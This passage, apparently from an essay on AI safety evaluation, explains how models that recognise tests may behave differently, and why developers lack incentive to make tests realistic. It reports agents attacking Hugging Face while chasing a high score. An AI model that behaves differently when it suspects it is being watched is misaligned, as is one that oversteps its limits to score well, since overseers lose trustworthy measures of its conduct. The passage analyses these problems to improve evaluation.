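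Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats its situation as a test may pursue a high score by taking risks it would otherwise have no reason to take, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

A developer that has to publish its results may have little reason to make its tests more realistic. In the simple case above, doing so would raise the published rate of misbehaviour from 2 per cent towards 10 without making the model more dangerous. A competitor that kept the unrealistic test would appear to have the safer model. Publishing how often a model's outputs mentioned a possible test would help readers spot the difference between the tests, but it would miss cases where the model detected signs of a test without mentioning them.
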